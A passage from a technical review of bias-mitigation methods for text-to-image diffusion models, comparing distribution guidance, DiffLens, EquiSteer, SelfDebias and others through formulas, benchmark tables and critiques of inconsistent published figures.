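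The difference therefore seems to come from how the two tests counted faces. The 2024 definition of FD averages a classifier's probabilities, so a classifier that gives intermediate probabilities to many faces without glasses inflates the measured share with glasses. d'Audiffret and colleagues counted each face under its more probable label. The tests also defined race differently. The 2024 test counted brown-skinned faces as Black, while the re-run used only the "White" and "Black" outputs of FairFace, a face classifier trained on racially balanced data.

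The re-run changes the results for glasses most. Guidance almost exactly reached its target in the 2024 count. In the newer count, the generator was far more one-sided before guidance, and guidance shifted its output further but only to 37 percent.

d'Audiffret and colleagues also tried to make every face in a batch a Black woman. Distribution guidance did not reach this target in their runs, so they switched to sample guidance with the same predictors. This fits the method's weak push on faces far from the boundary.

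### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

For gender and glasses, the re-run adjusted its counts with CLEAM, a correction that Teo and colleagues proposed in 2023. Let $p^*$ be the true share of one attribute value, such as women. If the classifier recognises a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the women and a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the men, it will report a share of women equal to

$$\hat p = \alpha_0\,p^* + (1-\alpha_1)(1-p^*)$$

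The second term counts the men it mistakes for women. Solving for the true share gives

$$p^* = \frac{\hat p-(1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1}$$

For the classifier that labels one woman in ten as a man, the formula changes the reported share of women from 45 percent to 0.45/0.9, or 50 percent.

The classifiers in the re-run were much better than that. The gender classifier recognised 98.9 percent of women and 96.8 percent of men in test photographs, so it would give a perfectly balanced batch an FD of 0.015. The glasses classifier would give a perfectly balanced batch an FD of 0.023. Corrections of this size hardly affect the scores of distribution guidance, but they matter when the FD reported for a method is near zero.

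The correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes on generated faces as often as on photographs, which may not hold for faces that guidance has left ambiguous. d'Audiffret and colleagues could not apply it to race, because CelebA-HQ has no race labels from which to measure the classifier's accuracy. The correction also fixes only the measurement, not any miscount by the predictor inside the sampler.

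### More than two groups

Shi and colleagues divided age into three groups and race into four. They applied the guidance and editing methods, including their own method, DiffLens, only to the bottleneck.

| Method on P2 | Gender FD | Age FD | Race FD | Gender FID | Age FID | Race FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.226 | 0.592 | 0.718 | 33.38 | 33.38 | 33.38 |
| Latent editing | 0.003 | 0.606 | 0.317 | 29.85 | 33.71 | 34.61 |
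| Distribution guidance | 0.048 | 0.511 | 0.494 | 31.31 | 34.21 | 36.19 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 31.93 | 31.71 | 33.47 |

Distribution guidance reduced FD by 79 percent for gender, but by only 31 percent for race and 14 percent for age. No method came close to balancing age. Before guidance, the age FD was 0.592, which means that the largest group made up about 82 percent of the faces if the other two were equal in size. Guidance lowered that share only to 75 percent on the same assumption.

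Parihar and colleagues had claimed success with the same numbers of groups. They divided age at 20 and 60, and race into White, Black, Asian and Indian, and wrote that their method beat both no guidance and sample guidance in every case. The results printed with this claim do not support it. In at least one public version of the paper, all twelve figures in the table for age and race also appear in the table for pairs of two-valued attributes. The distribution guidance row repeats the other table's figures for universal guidance, and the sample guidance row repeats its figures for latent editing. As printed, the figures show that distribution guidance made the age mix worse, with an FD of 0.283 against 0.256 without guidance. But the figures must belong to the pairs, since 0.256 is the average of the unguided FDs for gender and two-way race.

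*Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance*, published in May 2026, repeated the mistake by reprinting these figures as results for age and race. The FD improvements it reported over the older method, 7.7 and 20.9 percent, are the differences between its own scores and the misplaced latent-editing figures. Shi and colleagues' test is therefore the better guide to how distribution guidance handles several groups in face images.

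Part of the difficulty follows from the method's loss. With several attribute values, let $p_{ik}$ be the predicted probability that image $i$ has value $k$, $q_k$ the average of these probabilities over the batch, and $r_k$ the target share. The slope of the chi-square distance with respect to the classifier's score $z_{ik}$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ik}} = \frac{2}{N}\,p_{ik}\Big(e_k-\sum_j p_{ij}\,e_j\Big),\qquad e_k=\frac{q_k-r_k}{r_k}$$

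Suppose a batch is 90 percent adult, 5 percent young and 5 percent old, and the target is a third each. Without the shared factor $2/N$, a face that the classifier scores as 98 percent adult and 1 percent old has a slope of 0.025 toward "old". A face scored as 50 percent adult and 45 percent old has a slope of 0.57, about 23 times as large. So if few faces in the batch are close to looking old, the share of old faces hardly rises.

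### How DiffLens edits the bottleneck

Distribution guidance shifts the whole vector of bottleneck features. Shi and colleagues argue that this could unintentionally change other attributes, because a single activation can take part in several unrelated concepts. DiffLens therefore first translates the activations into features that are meant to have one meaning each. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation vector $h$ with a few entries from a large dictionary:

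$$s=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Shi and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 32 to 128. The dictionary for P2 has 4,096 entries, eight times the number of channels at each position of its bottleneck. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible and uses no labels, but it needs 35,000 images from P2 and 100,000 from Stable Diffusion.

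DiffLens then has to find the entries that carry the attribute. It uses a light classifier on these features, trained in the manner of distribution guidance, whose output $F$ is the probability of a value such as "male". The importance of entry $i$ is

$$S_i=(s_i-s_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(s'+a(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,da$$

where $s'$ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The integral adds up how much the entry changes the classifier's output as the features move from the baseline to their actual values. DiffLens sums the scores over a thousand generated images and selects the highest-scoring entries.

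During generation, it multiplies only those entries by a constant $\beta$, giving $\tilde s$, and adds the difference back to the original activations:

$$h \leftarrow h+W_{\text{dec}}(\tilde s-s)$$

Because DiffLens adds back only the difference, the image keeps details that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The constants are tuned by hand and are about 1.4 to 1.5 for gender and 5 for Black faces. DiffLens chooses at random which value to strengthen and never checks the mix of the batch, so in this respect it resembles sample guidance.

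A test on gender with parts of the method removed suggests that the dictionary accounts for much of the method's performance. When Shi and colleagues selected and scaled raw bottleneck activations by the same importance score, the FD was 0.072 and the FID was 41.68. With the dictionary, the FD was 0.002 and the FID was 31.93, and the results stayed more similar to the model's unedited images.

The features that DiffLens found are not perfectly separate. Some of the gender features control short hair or a moustache, and a feature for a sideways pose affects both age and gender, apparently because the model often shows older men in that pose. DiffLens also still needs a classifier in addition to the autoencoder.

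### Four occupations on Stable Diffusion

For Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues generated faces of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, and averaged the scores over the four occupations. The table also includes ICM, a 2026 method by Zaleska and colleagues. D'Audiffret and colleagues report its scores under the same protocol in their comparison.

| Method on Stable Diffusion | Gender FD | Age FD | Race FD | Gender FID | Age FID | Race FID |
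|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 | 120.1 | 120.1 |
| Latent editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166.1 | 200.9 | 153.1 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 151.7 | 147.7 | 126.9 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 | 113.8 | 128.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 | 161.5 | 161.5 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122.1 | 114.9 | 116.9 |
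| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 | 99.2 | 119.9 |

Distribution guidance improved the average gender split from about 90/10 to 66/34, still far from the near-perfect balance that the 2024 paper reported for doctors. It also worsened FID for every attribute, whereas gender guidance in 2024 had slightly improved FID on every prompt.

Several differences in the set-up could explain this. Shi and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 images per attribute value, from prompts such as "a male old Indian person", while the 2024 gender classifier was trained on 10,000 images in total. The occupations they tested included two that Stable Diffusion usually shows as women. They say they work mainly on the clean-estimate term of the DDIM step. If they did so for distribution guidance too, without lowering the strength, the guidance would have been much stronger than its developers intended,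 which could have damaged the images.

Guidance failed most strikingly on race, where the FD barely moved. A weak push on distant faces can't be the main reason, because race was less one-sided than gender, with the largest racial group making up at most about 73 percent of the unguided images. Guidance did change the images, whose CLIP similarity to the unguided versions was 0.826 for race and 0.848 for gender, where 1 means identical. The classifier's gradient thus seems to have altered the images without altering the race that FairFace detected. Parihar and colleagues had roughly halved the FD for race on Stable Diffusion, but they measured it with CLIP.

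Latent Direction, a 2024 method by Li and colleagues, also edits the bottleneck, and its low FDs for age and race show that the layer itself isn't the obstacle. It uses prompts instead of labelled images. It generates images from a prompt that names an attribute value, then deletes the value from the prompt and learns a vector that restores it when added to the bottleneck features. The operator later adds the vector for each value to the desired share of images. Each image receives the full vector, so the edit is no weaker for faces far from the boundary. This may explain the low FDs for age and race, but the method's FD for gender was worse than that of distribution guidance. Shi and colleagues say that Latent Direction often overcorrects, and its images for age were less similar to the originals than those of any other method in the test.

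Fine-tuning, a method by Shen and colleagues that retrains part of the model, worked well for gender and race but not at all for age. Its FID and similarity scores are identical for all three attributes, so Shi and colleagues evidently tested a single retrained model, perhaps one that Shen and colleagues did not train to balance age. ICM uses probes trained on labelled data to find where the model represents an attribute. It substantially reduced the FD for all three attributes and kept the FID near or below that of the unguided model.

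The age scores also depend on an odd target. An even split into three groups requires a third of the doctors and firefighters to look younger than 20, which few operators would want. Coming close to this target is better evidence of strong control than of sensible balance. The FD here averages probabilities, so faces that fall between young and adult can also contribute to a good score.

d'Audiffret and colleagues measured unguided Stable Diffusion again and got FDs within 0.005 of the earlier values, so the scoring is reproducible. They did not rerun distribution guidance on Stable Diffusion, and instead reprinted Shi and colleagues' figures. Distribution guidance's poor results on this model therefore come from one run by Shi and colleagues, who have a competing method.

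Neither group tested hard prompt search, although Shi and colleagues' classifiers for Stable Diffusion and Latent Direction were both trained on images made with prompts that name the attribute.

### Scores from different papers

The glasses count shows how much FD depends on the classifier, and FID depends just as strongly on the reference images. P2 without guidance has an FID of 54.6 for gender in the 2024 paper and 33.4 in Shi and colleagues' test. Stable Diffusion's FID is about 70 to 72 in the 2024 paper but 120 in Shi and colleagues' test, because they compared pictures of people at work with FFHQ, a collection of ordinary portraits.

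A method can therefore look better or worse merely because of the table in which it appears. *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* gives the stronger version of its method FIDs of 34.6 for gender, 39.8 for race and 48.8 for eyeglasses on P2. It lists them beside figures for distribution guidance that match the 2024 paper's and are all higher, between 50 and 53. When d'Audiffret and colleagues ran both methods and scored them against the same reference sets, the order reversed:

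| Method on P2, same scoring | Gender FD | Race FD | Eyeglasses FD | Gender FID | Race FID | Eyeglasses FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution guidance | 0.043 | 0.182 | 0.187 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Score guidance | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.075 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 66.8 |

Score guidance balanced the faces better than distribution guidance, as its developers had reported, but its FIDs were 13 to 16 points worse. d'Audiffret and colleagues suspect that the original paper used a different reference set.

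Published figures also conflict on how distribution guidance compares with text-side methods. Korada and colleagues listed an FD of 0.028 for UCE on the gender of a generic person, practically equal to the 0.024 for distribution guidance. *Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* lists 0.178 for UCE on what appears to be the same test, with the same unguided score of 0.317. It also lists FDs of 0.118 for doctors and 0.216 for firefighters with UCE, against 0.015 and 0.093 with distribution guidance. Distribution guidance has a clear advantage over UCE on gender too if the higher figures are right, but none for a generic person if the 0.028 is right.

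## Prompts that already state or imply an attribute

A user who types "a photo of a male doctor" has specified the doctor's gender, so a balancing method should not steer those images. Distribution guidance steers them anyway, because its loss compares the average prediction for the batch with the target regardless of the prompt. Parihar and colleagues balanced only neutral prompts in the paper and its supplement, so they did not test this case. They used "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" only to generate training images for the predictor.

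### What the formula implies for "a male doctor"

What follows is a derivation from the update rule, not a test result. With an even target, and without the factor $1/N$ and the vector $w_t$ that all images share, the push on image $i$ is

$$g_i = 8\,(q-0.5)\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the image shows a man, $q$ is the batch average, and a positive value means a push toward "female". Suppose that every image of "a male doctor" has a $p_i$ of 0.98. The push is then 8 × 0.48 × 0.0196 = 0.075. If every image in a neutral batch stood at 0.75, the push would be 8 × 0.25 × 0.1875 = 0.375, five times as large.

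So guidance pushes the male doctors toward "female", but weakly. The batches differ even more in the effect on the predictions, since one small step would lower the predicted probability about 48 times as much in the neutral batch as in the batch of male doctors.

The guidance push is stronger when the prediction is less certain. If all the images have the same predicted probability, the push peaks at 0.385 when that probability is 0.79. The probabilities for a batch of male doctors may well be near that value early in sampling, when the images are mostly noise. Gender also takes shape in this phase, so the push could be strongest when it has the most effect.

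The stated attribute might be protected because the denoiser receives the word "male" at every step, including in decoder layers after the edited bottleneck. The predictor's output may also be confident from the start, because the encoder's cross-attention layers have already mixed the prompt into the features it uses. Parihar and colleagues don't say whether they kept the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" in place while collecting training features. If they did, the predictor may have learned to detect the word as well as the face. It would then give probabilities near 0.98 from the first step, and the push would stay small throughout.

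Sample guidance should do more damage here, because it would assign "female" to half of the male doctors and push each with a factor of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The two kinds of guidance performed almost equally well on Stable Diffusion with neutral prompts, so the batch-wide loss may matter more when the prompt states an attribute.

### One batch with several prompts

Pooling different users' requests can hide a skew even when all the prompts are neutral, and it does more harm when some prompts state a gender. Suppose 50 images from "a doctor" each have a 0.6 probability of being classified as "male", and 50 from "a female nurse" each have a probability of 0.02. The average, 0.31, is below the target, so guidance pushes all 100 images toward "male".

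| Images | Probability of "male" | Push if all 100 images were of this kind | Push in the mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | 0.60 | 0.192 toward "female" | 0.365 toward "male" |
| "A female nurse" | 0.02 | 0.075 toward "male" | 0.030 toward "male" |

In a batch of only doctors, the loss would push the images toward "female", since 60 percent male is above the target of half. In the mixed batch it pushes them toward "male", and nearly twice as hard. If the nurses stay at 0.02, the loss reaches zero only when the doctors average 0.98. Requests for women would thus cause other users to receive almost only male doctors.

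### Which methods keep a stated gender

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, tested several debiasing methods on prompts that state a gender. For each of eight occupations, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 1,000 images for the neutral prompt and 300 for each stated gender, then classified the images with CLIP. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, ran their own method under nearly the same protocol. The table averages the results over the eight occupations.

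| Method | Neutral prompt: gap from 50% | Prompt says "female": share of women | Prompt says "male": share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40 points | 100% | 99% |
| Fair Diffusion | 17 points | 91% | 47% |
| UCE | 40 points | 99% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning | 26 points | 98% | 95% |
| Latent Direction | 24 points | 100% | 65% |
| Kim and colleagues | 17 points | 99% | 97% |
| EquiSteer | 5 points | 99% | 99% |

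The word "male" in the prompt had almost no effect on Fair Diffusion's results. The method randomly selects half of the images to steer toward "female", and about half came out as women, so steering against the prompt nearly always worked.

Latent Direction is the most informative comparison for distribution guidance because it also edits the bottleneck and also picked a gender at random for each image. If about half of the images received the "female" vector and the rest stayed male, about seven in ten of the edits that contradicted the prompt overrode it. A bottleneck edit can therefore override a word in the prompt even though cross-attention supplies that word again at every step. Distribution guidance would probably override the prompt less often because its push, unlike Latent Direction's, weakens as the predictor becomes confident.

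The high scores for "female" don't show that these methods respect the prompt. With Latent Direction, the share of men among teachers fell from 22 to 8 percent on neutral prompts, even though half the images should have received the "male" vector. That vector was evidently too weak to change much with any prompt.

Kim and colleagues removed the eight test occupations from the list that UCE edits, so UCE's 40-point gap on neutral prompts shows only that its edits did not carry over to other occupations. Even so, "a male nurse" produced men only 54 percent of the time, because the edits had weakened the word "male" for an occupation that UCE had not edited.

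### Changing only the end of the prompt's embedding

Kim and colleagues' own method works on the embedding. Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns every prompt into a list of fixed length, with a marker that closes the text and padding after it. The method computes a direction for an attribute $k$, such as "female", by subtracting the embedding of an empty text, $a_k=\phi(k)-\phi(\text{""})$. It then adds this direction to part of the prompt's embedding $c$:

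$$\hat c = c + m\odot a_k$$

The mask $m$ is 0 for the words of the prompt and 1 from the closing marker onward. The method chooses the gender at random for each image. It uses only $\hat c$ for the first part of denoising, then alternates between $\hat c$ and $c$. The length of the first part depends on the model.

When Kim and colleagues added the "female" direction at every position, "a photo of a male" followed by an occupation produced mostly women. Appending the word "female" to the prompt also interfered with the stated gender. But when they used a mask to add the direction only from the closing marker onward, the same prompts produced mostly men. The mask likely works because it leaves the vector for "male" intact, and that vector outweighs the direction added in the padding. A neutral prompt contains nothing to oppose that direction.

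In another experiment, they used a prompt such as "a photo of a female CEO" for the first part of denoising and the neutral prompt for the rest. The share of women increased with the length of the first part, which supports the concern about early steps.

The mild push has a drawback on neutral prompts, where only 16 percent of technicians were women and 4 percent of nurses were men. Kim and colleagues also tried 35 occupations in five other phrasings, such as "a painting of a nurse" and "a nurse laughing". For many of these, the method barely changed the share of women, which stayed at 6 percent for drivers, 3 percent for janitors and 98 percent for nurses.

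Stable Diffusion 2 shows the same trade-off. Fair Diffusion left an average gap of 17 points on neutral prompts, against 36 for Kim and colleagues' method. But when the prompt stated a gender, Fair Diffusion kept it in only about three quarters of images, while Kim and colleagues' method kept it in nearly all. Their method therefore preserves stated attributes partly because it changes every image so little.

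A prompt may also have no person in it. Kim and colleagues generated images from 30,000 ordinary captions and found that Fair Diffusion gave a cat a human face and a giraffe human-like features. Distribution guidance could cause similar damage because its predictor outputs a probability of "male" even for a car. Unless those meaningless probabilities happen to average 0.5, guidance will change the cars.

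### EquiSteer's gate

EquiSteer first checks whether the prompt states the attribute, and intervenes only if it does not. The check uses the output of one cross-attention layer at the first denoising step. Gaintseva and colleagues computed a steering vector $s^a$ for each attribute value $a$ from paired prompts, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach". The vector marks the direction in which the layer's output changes between the two. For a new prompt, the method calculates

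$$d^a=\max_k\,\langle o_k,\,s^a\rangle$$

where $o_k$ is the layer's output at image position $k$. A large value means that some part of the image is already receiving a strong signal for $a$. The threshold is halfway between the average for prompts that state the attribute and the average for neutral ones:

$$\theta^a=\tfrac12\big(\bar d^{\,a}_{\text{specific}}+\bar d^{\,a}_{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

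If $d^a$ exceeds the threshold $\theta^a$ for any value of the attribute, the model generates the image as usual. For gender, Gaintseva and colleagues set the threshold using pictures of cleaners and counselors, two occupations not used in the test.

Otherwise EquiSteer picks a value at random and steers the image toward it. At every step and cross-attention layer, it replaces the output $o$ with

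$$o' = (I-UU^{T})\,o+\alpha\,s^{a}$$

The columns of $U$ span the steering vectors for all values of the attribute, so the first term removes any signal for "male" or "female" already present. The second term adds the chosen signal at the strength $\alpha$ typical of prompts that state it.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the components on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each score is the distance from a 50 percent share, so a perfect score is 0 for neutral prompts and 0.5 for prompts that state a gender.

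| Version | Neutral prompts | Prompt says "female" | Prompt says "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | 0.165 | 0.481 | 0.379 |
| Remove old signals, then add the vector | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.230 |
| The same, with the gate | 0.051 | 0.492 | 0.495 |

On prompts that say "male", the better-balanced version scored 0.230 without the gate, or about 73 percent men, and 0.495 with it, or 99.5 percent. The true figure without the gate could be lower than 73 percent, because the score measures only the distance from an even split, not which gender is in the majority. "A male teacher" scored 0.10, which could mean 60 percent men or 40 percent.

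The first column is harder to explain, because a gate can only switch the intervention off and so should not improve the balance on neutral prompts, yet the gap fell from 0.095 to 0.051. Chance may account for part of this. Without the gate, each occupation's score is a whole number of hundredths, which suggests samples of 100 images, and 100 flips of a fair coin would give an average gap of 0.04.

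In another test in the same paper, Gaintseva and colleagues multiplied the threshold by different factors, measured the effect on the same model, and got a much less favorable result.

| Threshold on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Neutral prompts: gap | "Male" kept | "Female" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (never intervene) | 0.430 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Default | 0.253 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| 1.5 times the default | 0.128 | 99.0% | 93.2% |
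| Twice the default | 0.113 | 96.0% | 88.0% |

At the default threshold the gap was 0.253, five times the 0.051 in the main test. Sampling error is far too small to explain this. By a rough calculation, the gate would have had to skip about half of the neutral images to produce this gap, but elsewhere Gaintseva and colleagues report that it wrongly skips 5 percent. The gate clearly protects stated attributes, but how much it reduces steering on neutral prompts remains uncertain.

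The best threshold also varies between models. Doubling it was harmless on SDXL, but on SANA, a transformer model, prompts stating a gender then produced that gender only 56 to 59 percent of the time.

Long prompts tend to have larger values of $d^a$, so the gate may treat a long neutral prompt as if it stated a gender. The gate also makes one decision for the whole image, so in "a male doctor and a nurse", the word "male" can switch off balancing for the nurse as well.

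Gaintseva and colleagues also tested whether the gate could detect religion, disability and wealth. It separated prompts such as "a Muslim man" from "a man" without error. Each comparison used 20 images from each of two prompts. The results show that the two prompts produce different activations, but not whether one threshold would work across many ways of stating a religion.

### Adding a gate to distribution guidance

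A similar gate would fit into distribution guidance without changing the predictor. The operator would leave every image whose prompt states the attribute out of both the average and the update. If $G$ is the set of remaining images, the loss would use

$$q_G=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}p_i$$

In the mixed batch above, $G$ would contain only the doctors. Their average is 0.6, so guidance would push them slightly toward "female", and the nurses would stay as they are.

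The bottleneck classifier itself might be used to detect when a prompt already specifies an attribute, and so to decide whether to steer. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, and the seventh is in the bottleneck. Gaintseva and colleagues found the clearest difference between neutral and attribute-specific prompts at layers 4 to 8. The classifier might therefore detect a stated gender at the first step, when the image is still noise. A word filter would be simpler, but it would miss prompts such as "a doctor and his patients".

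Another option is a separate target for each prompt, such as 100 percent men for "a male doctor". The form of the chi-square distance used here can't directly handle a 100 percent target, because its denominator, $r(1-r)$, is zero when the target $r$ is 1. A target of 98 percent avoids the division by zero, but the gradient for a given error is then about 13 times as large as with an even target, so the operator would have to reduce the strength. Leaving such images out of the loss is easier.

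Separate targets would be more useful for prompts that call for an uneven mix, and a language model could suggest them. *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance* (2025) already uses a language model to identify likely biases from the prompt before rebalancing the images. Neither Parihar and colleagues nor the groups that re-tested distribution guidance tried it with a gate or separate targets.

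### Attributes that the prompt only implies

The prompt "The Founding Fathers of the United States" implies white men without naming race or gender. A gate trained on words such as "male" may not detect this, and an operator cannot tell from the statistics of the generated images whether to intervene. In Kim and colleagues' test, more than 99 percent of the nurses from the unmodified model were women, and a model might depict the Founding Fathers as men just as consistently. Most operators would want to change only the nurses, but the predictor would be equally confident in both cases, and distribution guidance would push both batches equally hard toward the underrepresented gender.

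Lowering EquiSteer's threshold would not solve this either. At the standard threshold, the method raised the share of men among nurses to 43 percent, so the gate correctly treated most prompts for "a nurse" as neutral. A threshold low enough to leave prompts for historical roles unsteered might also leave the most strongly stereotyped prompts unsteered.

Comparing generated images with the training data can help show whether a prompt implies an attribute or the model has exaggerated a stereotype. Kim and colleagues report that men make up 11 percent of nurses in Stable Diffusion's training data but only 0.7 percent in the generated images. If a group really were all male, the training images should be nearly all male too. This comparison would only catch skews that the model exaggerates, so it would miss stereotypes that are already fully present in the training images.

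*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a system diversifies images of historical groups. Its benchmark has 756 entries, 600 for race and 156 for gender, each pairing an event with a group of participants. The language model GPT-4o generated the events and used Wikipedia passages to label who took part. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

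Wan and colleagues then asked the image models DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of each group. They wrote each prompt with and without a phrase asking for diversity, and used FairFace to sort the faces into seven racial groups. Accuracy in the table is the share of these seven groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. The last column gives the reported difference in diversity as a number of groups.

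| DALL-E 3, race | Accuracy | Racial groups shown beyond the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asks for people "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Adds that anyone can belong to the group, whatever their race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| First phrase, with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Second phrase, with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Either phrase lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On Stable Diffusion 2, accuracy fell by three to five points, perhaps because that model responds less to such instructions. For gender on DALL-E 3, the second phrase lowered accuracy from 78.4 to 69.7 percent. The first phrase's gender result is unreliable because all four of its printed scores for DALL-E 3 are identical to those for Stable Diffusion 2.

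The plain prompts already produced too many racial groups. Some of that error may come from FairFace, which has to distinguish white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces in group pictures. FairFace scored every version, so the drop in accuracy between rows is more reliable than the accuracy in any one row.

The last two rows show Wan and colleagues' remedy, in which a language model receives facts retrieved from Wikipedia about who was present and adds them to the image instructions. Accuracy was then higher than with the plain prompt. But the labels also came from Wikipedia, so the score partly measures whether the images match the source used to write their instructions. When the language model supplied the facts without retrieval, accuracy was lower, at 66.1 percent with the first phrase and 60.9 percent with the second.

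In February 2024 Google suspended pictures of people in its Gemini system after users complained about failures of this kind, in which images were historically inaccurate. Wan and colleagues study how instructions in the prompt, a different technique from distribution guidance, cause such errors.

They did not test distribution guidance, but their remedy suggests how an operator could choose its targets. The system would look up who belonged to a group and set $r$ accordingly, or turn guidance off. That would work best for pictures of one person, because the predictor gives a single probability for each image, even for a painting of 40 delegates.

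### Balancing one attribute can disturb another

A prompt can also imply something about an attribute that the operator isn't trying to balance. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for the face of a successful man with his house. UCE and Latent Direction made the men more racially varied, but they also changed the houses, which became run-down for some racial groups. This introduced a new stereotype, and the images no longer fit the word "successful".

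Park and colleagues' alternative adds an attribute such as "Black" through extra weights in the cross-attention layers. Training uses an outline of the person to discourage changes to the background. The method also learns how strongly to add the attribute, and a penalty drives the extra weights toward zero when the prompt and image already contain it.

This looks like a gradual version of EquiSteer's gate, but it protects a stated attribute only if the method randomly picks the same attribute. For example, the other half of the training pairs a picture of a woman with a prompt for a man, and teaches the module to restore the woman. If a user asks for "a male doctor" and the method picks "female", this training should lead it to override the user, though the paper does not report this as a result.

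### Ducks on land

In one test in their supplement, Parihar and colleagues balanced an attribute that the prompt implies. Stable Diffusion usually puts ducks on water and crows on land. The researchers generated 10,000 pictures of land and water backgrounds, trained a bottleneck classifier to tell the two apart, and then used distribution guidance with the prompts "a photo of a duck" and "a photo of a crow".

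They report equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for both birds, but show only example pictures, without counts or quality scores. If the examples are representative, guidance can override what a prompt implies even when the unguided model strongly favors one value. Backgrounds may be easier to change than gender, so these results don't show how guidance would affect the prompt "a male doctor".

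The test comes from research on classifiers that recognize a bird by its surroundings. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset for that problem, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier trained on these pictures may label any bird on water a water bird. An equal split of backgrounds is a sensible target for the training data, because the classifier then has to rely on the bird itself.

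An even split is the wrong target for pictures meant to show how ducks live, because ducks do spend much of their time on water. It removes this true correlation along with the exaggeration of it. An operator could ask for 80 percent water instead, but someone who knows about ducks would have to supply that figure.

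## SelfDebias: balancing groups that the system finds itself

SelfDebias, which Korada and colleagues published in December 2025, sorts a model's own images into groups by similarity, then steers each new batch toward an even mix of those groups. It doesn't require anyone to notice a skew or generate labelled pictures first. Parihar and colleagues had to do both to balance the backgrounds of ducks and crows, using labelled pictures of land and water. The bottleneck update is the same as in distribution guidance, except for the loss $L$.

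SelfDebias finds its own groups because some prompts have no obvious attribute to balance. Korada and colleagues mention peaceful scenery and bags, where it is hard to say in advance what a bias would be.

### Finding the groups

Clustering the bottleneck features directly would be the simplest approach. Korada and colleagues tried this with 2,000 images from the prompt "A face of a person". They split the images into two groups with k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around their averages, and used CLIP to label each image as male or female. On a two-dimensional plot, the groups did not match the labels. The researchers concluded that the features mix gender with other properties.

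They give only the plot and don't report how often the two sortings agree. Still, the result is compatible with the 92 percent accuracy that Parihar and colleagues got from linear classifiers on the face model's bottleneck features. K-means groups images by their largest differences, which may come from pose or framing. A classifier trained on labels can detect a smaller difference due to gender.

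SelfDebias therefore translates the features into CLIP's embedding space before clustering them. The preparation has three steps:

1. Generate 2,000 images for a prompt. Store each image's bottleneck features $h_i$ during denoising and the CLIP embedding $z_i$ of the finished picture.
2. Train a projector $g$, a two-layer network that takes the features and the timestep and predicts the 512 numbers of the CLIP embedding.
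3. Project the stored features and cluster the results.

The projector's training loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(h_i),z_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(g(h_i),z_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the images in a training batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is low when the prediction is closer to the image's own embedding than to the others. For faces, the predicted and true embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.93. That number alone proves little, since the embeddings of any two portraits are fairly similar. The loss is a better safeguard, because a projector that returned the average face every time would do no better than guessing.

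Clustering has two stages. The first compares several numbers of clusters by silhouette score. If $a$ is an image's average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The number of clusters with the best average score is selected, and it is usually between two and five. The second stage splits each cluster again, up to three levels deep, with a minimum cluster size of 5 percent of the images, or 100 of the 2,000.

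A single round of clustering can miss detail in the smaller groups. In an example from the supplement to *Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, a single round with six clusters split the larger group several times and left the smaller one whole. The two-stage version, also with six clusters, split both groups, and sample pictures from two of its clusters differed clearly by race.

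No one labels the images, but human descriptions still influence the groups. CLIP's training captions often identify a person as a man or a woman, which may be why faces separate by gender in its embedding space. SelfDebias also worked with OpenCLIP, raising the number of men in a sample from 3 to 14, but OpenCLIP learned from captions too. An encoder trained without captions might group the same faces by pose or background.

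### The loss and its target

During sampling, the projector turns each image's bottleneck features into a predicted embedding $\hat z_i$. The image then receives a share of every cluster, according to how close it is to the cluster's centre $c_j$:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\cos(\hat z_i,c_j)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\alpha\cos(\hat z_i,c_k)\big)}$$

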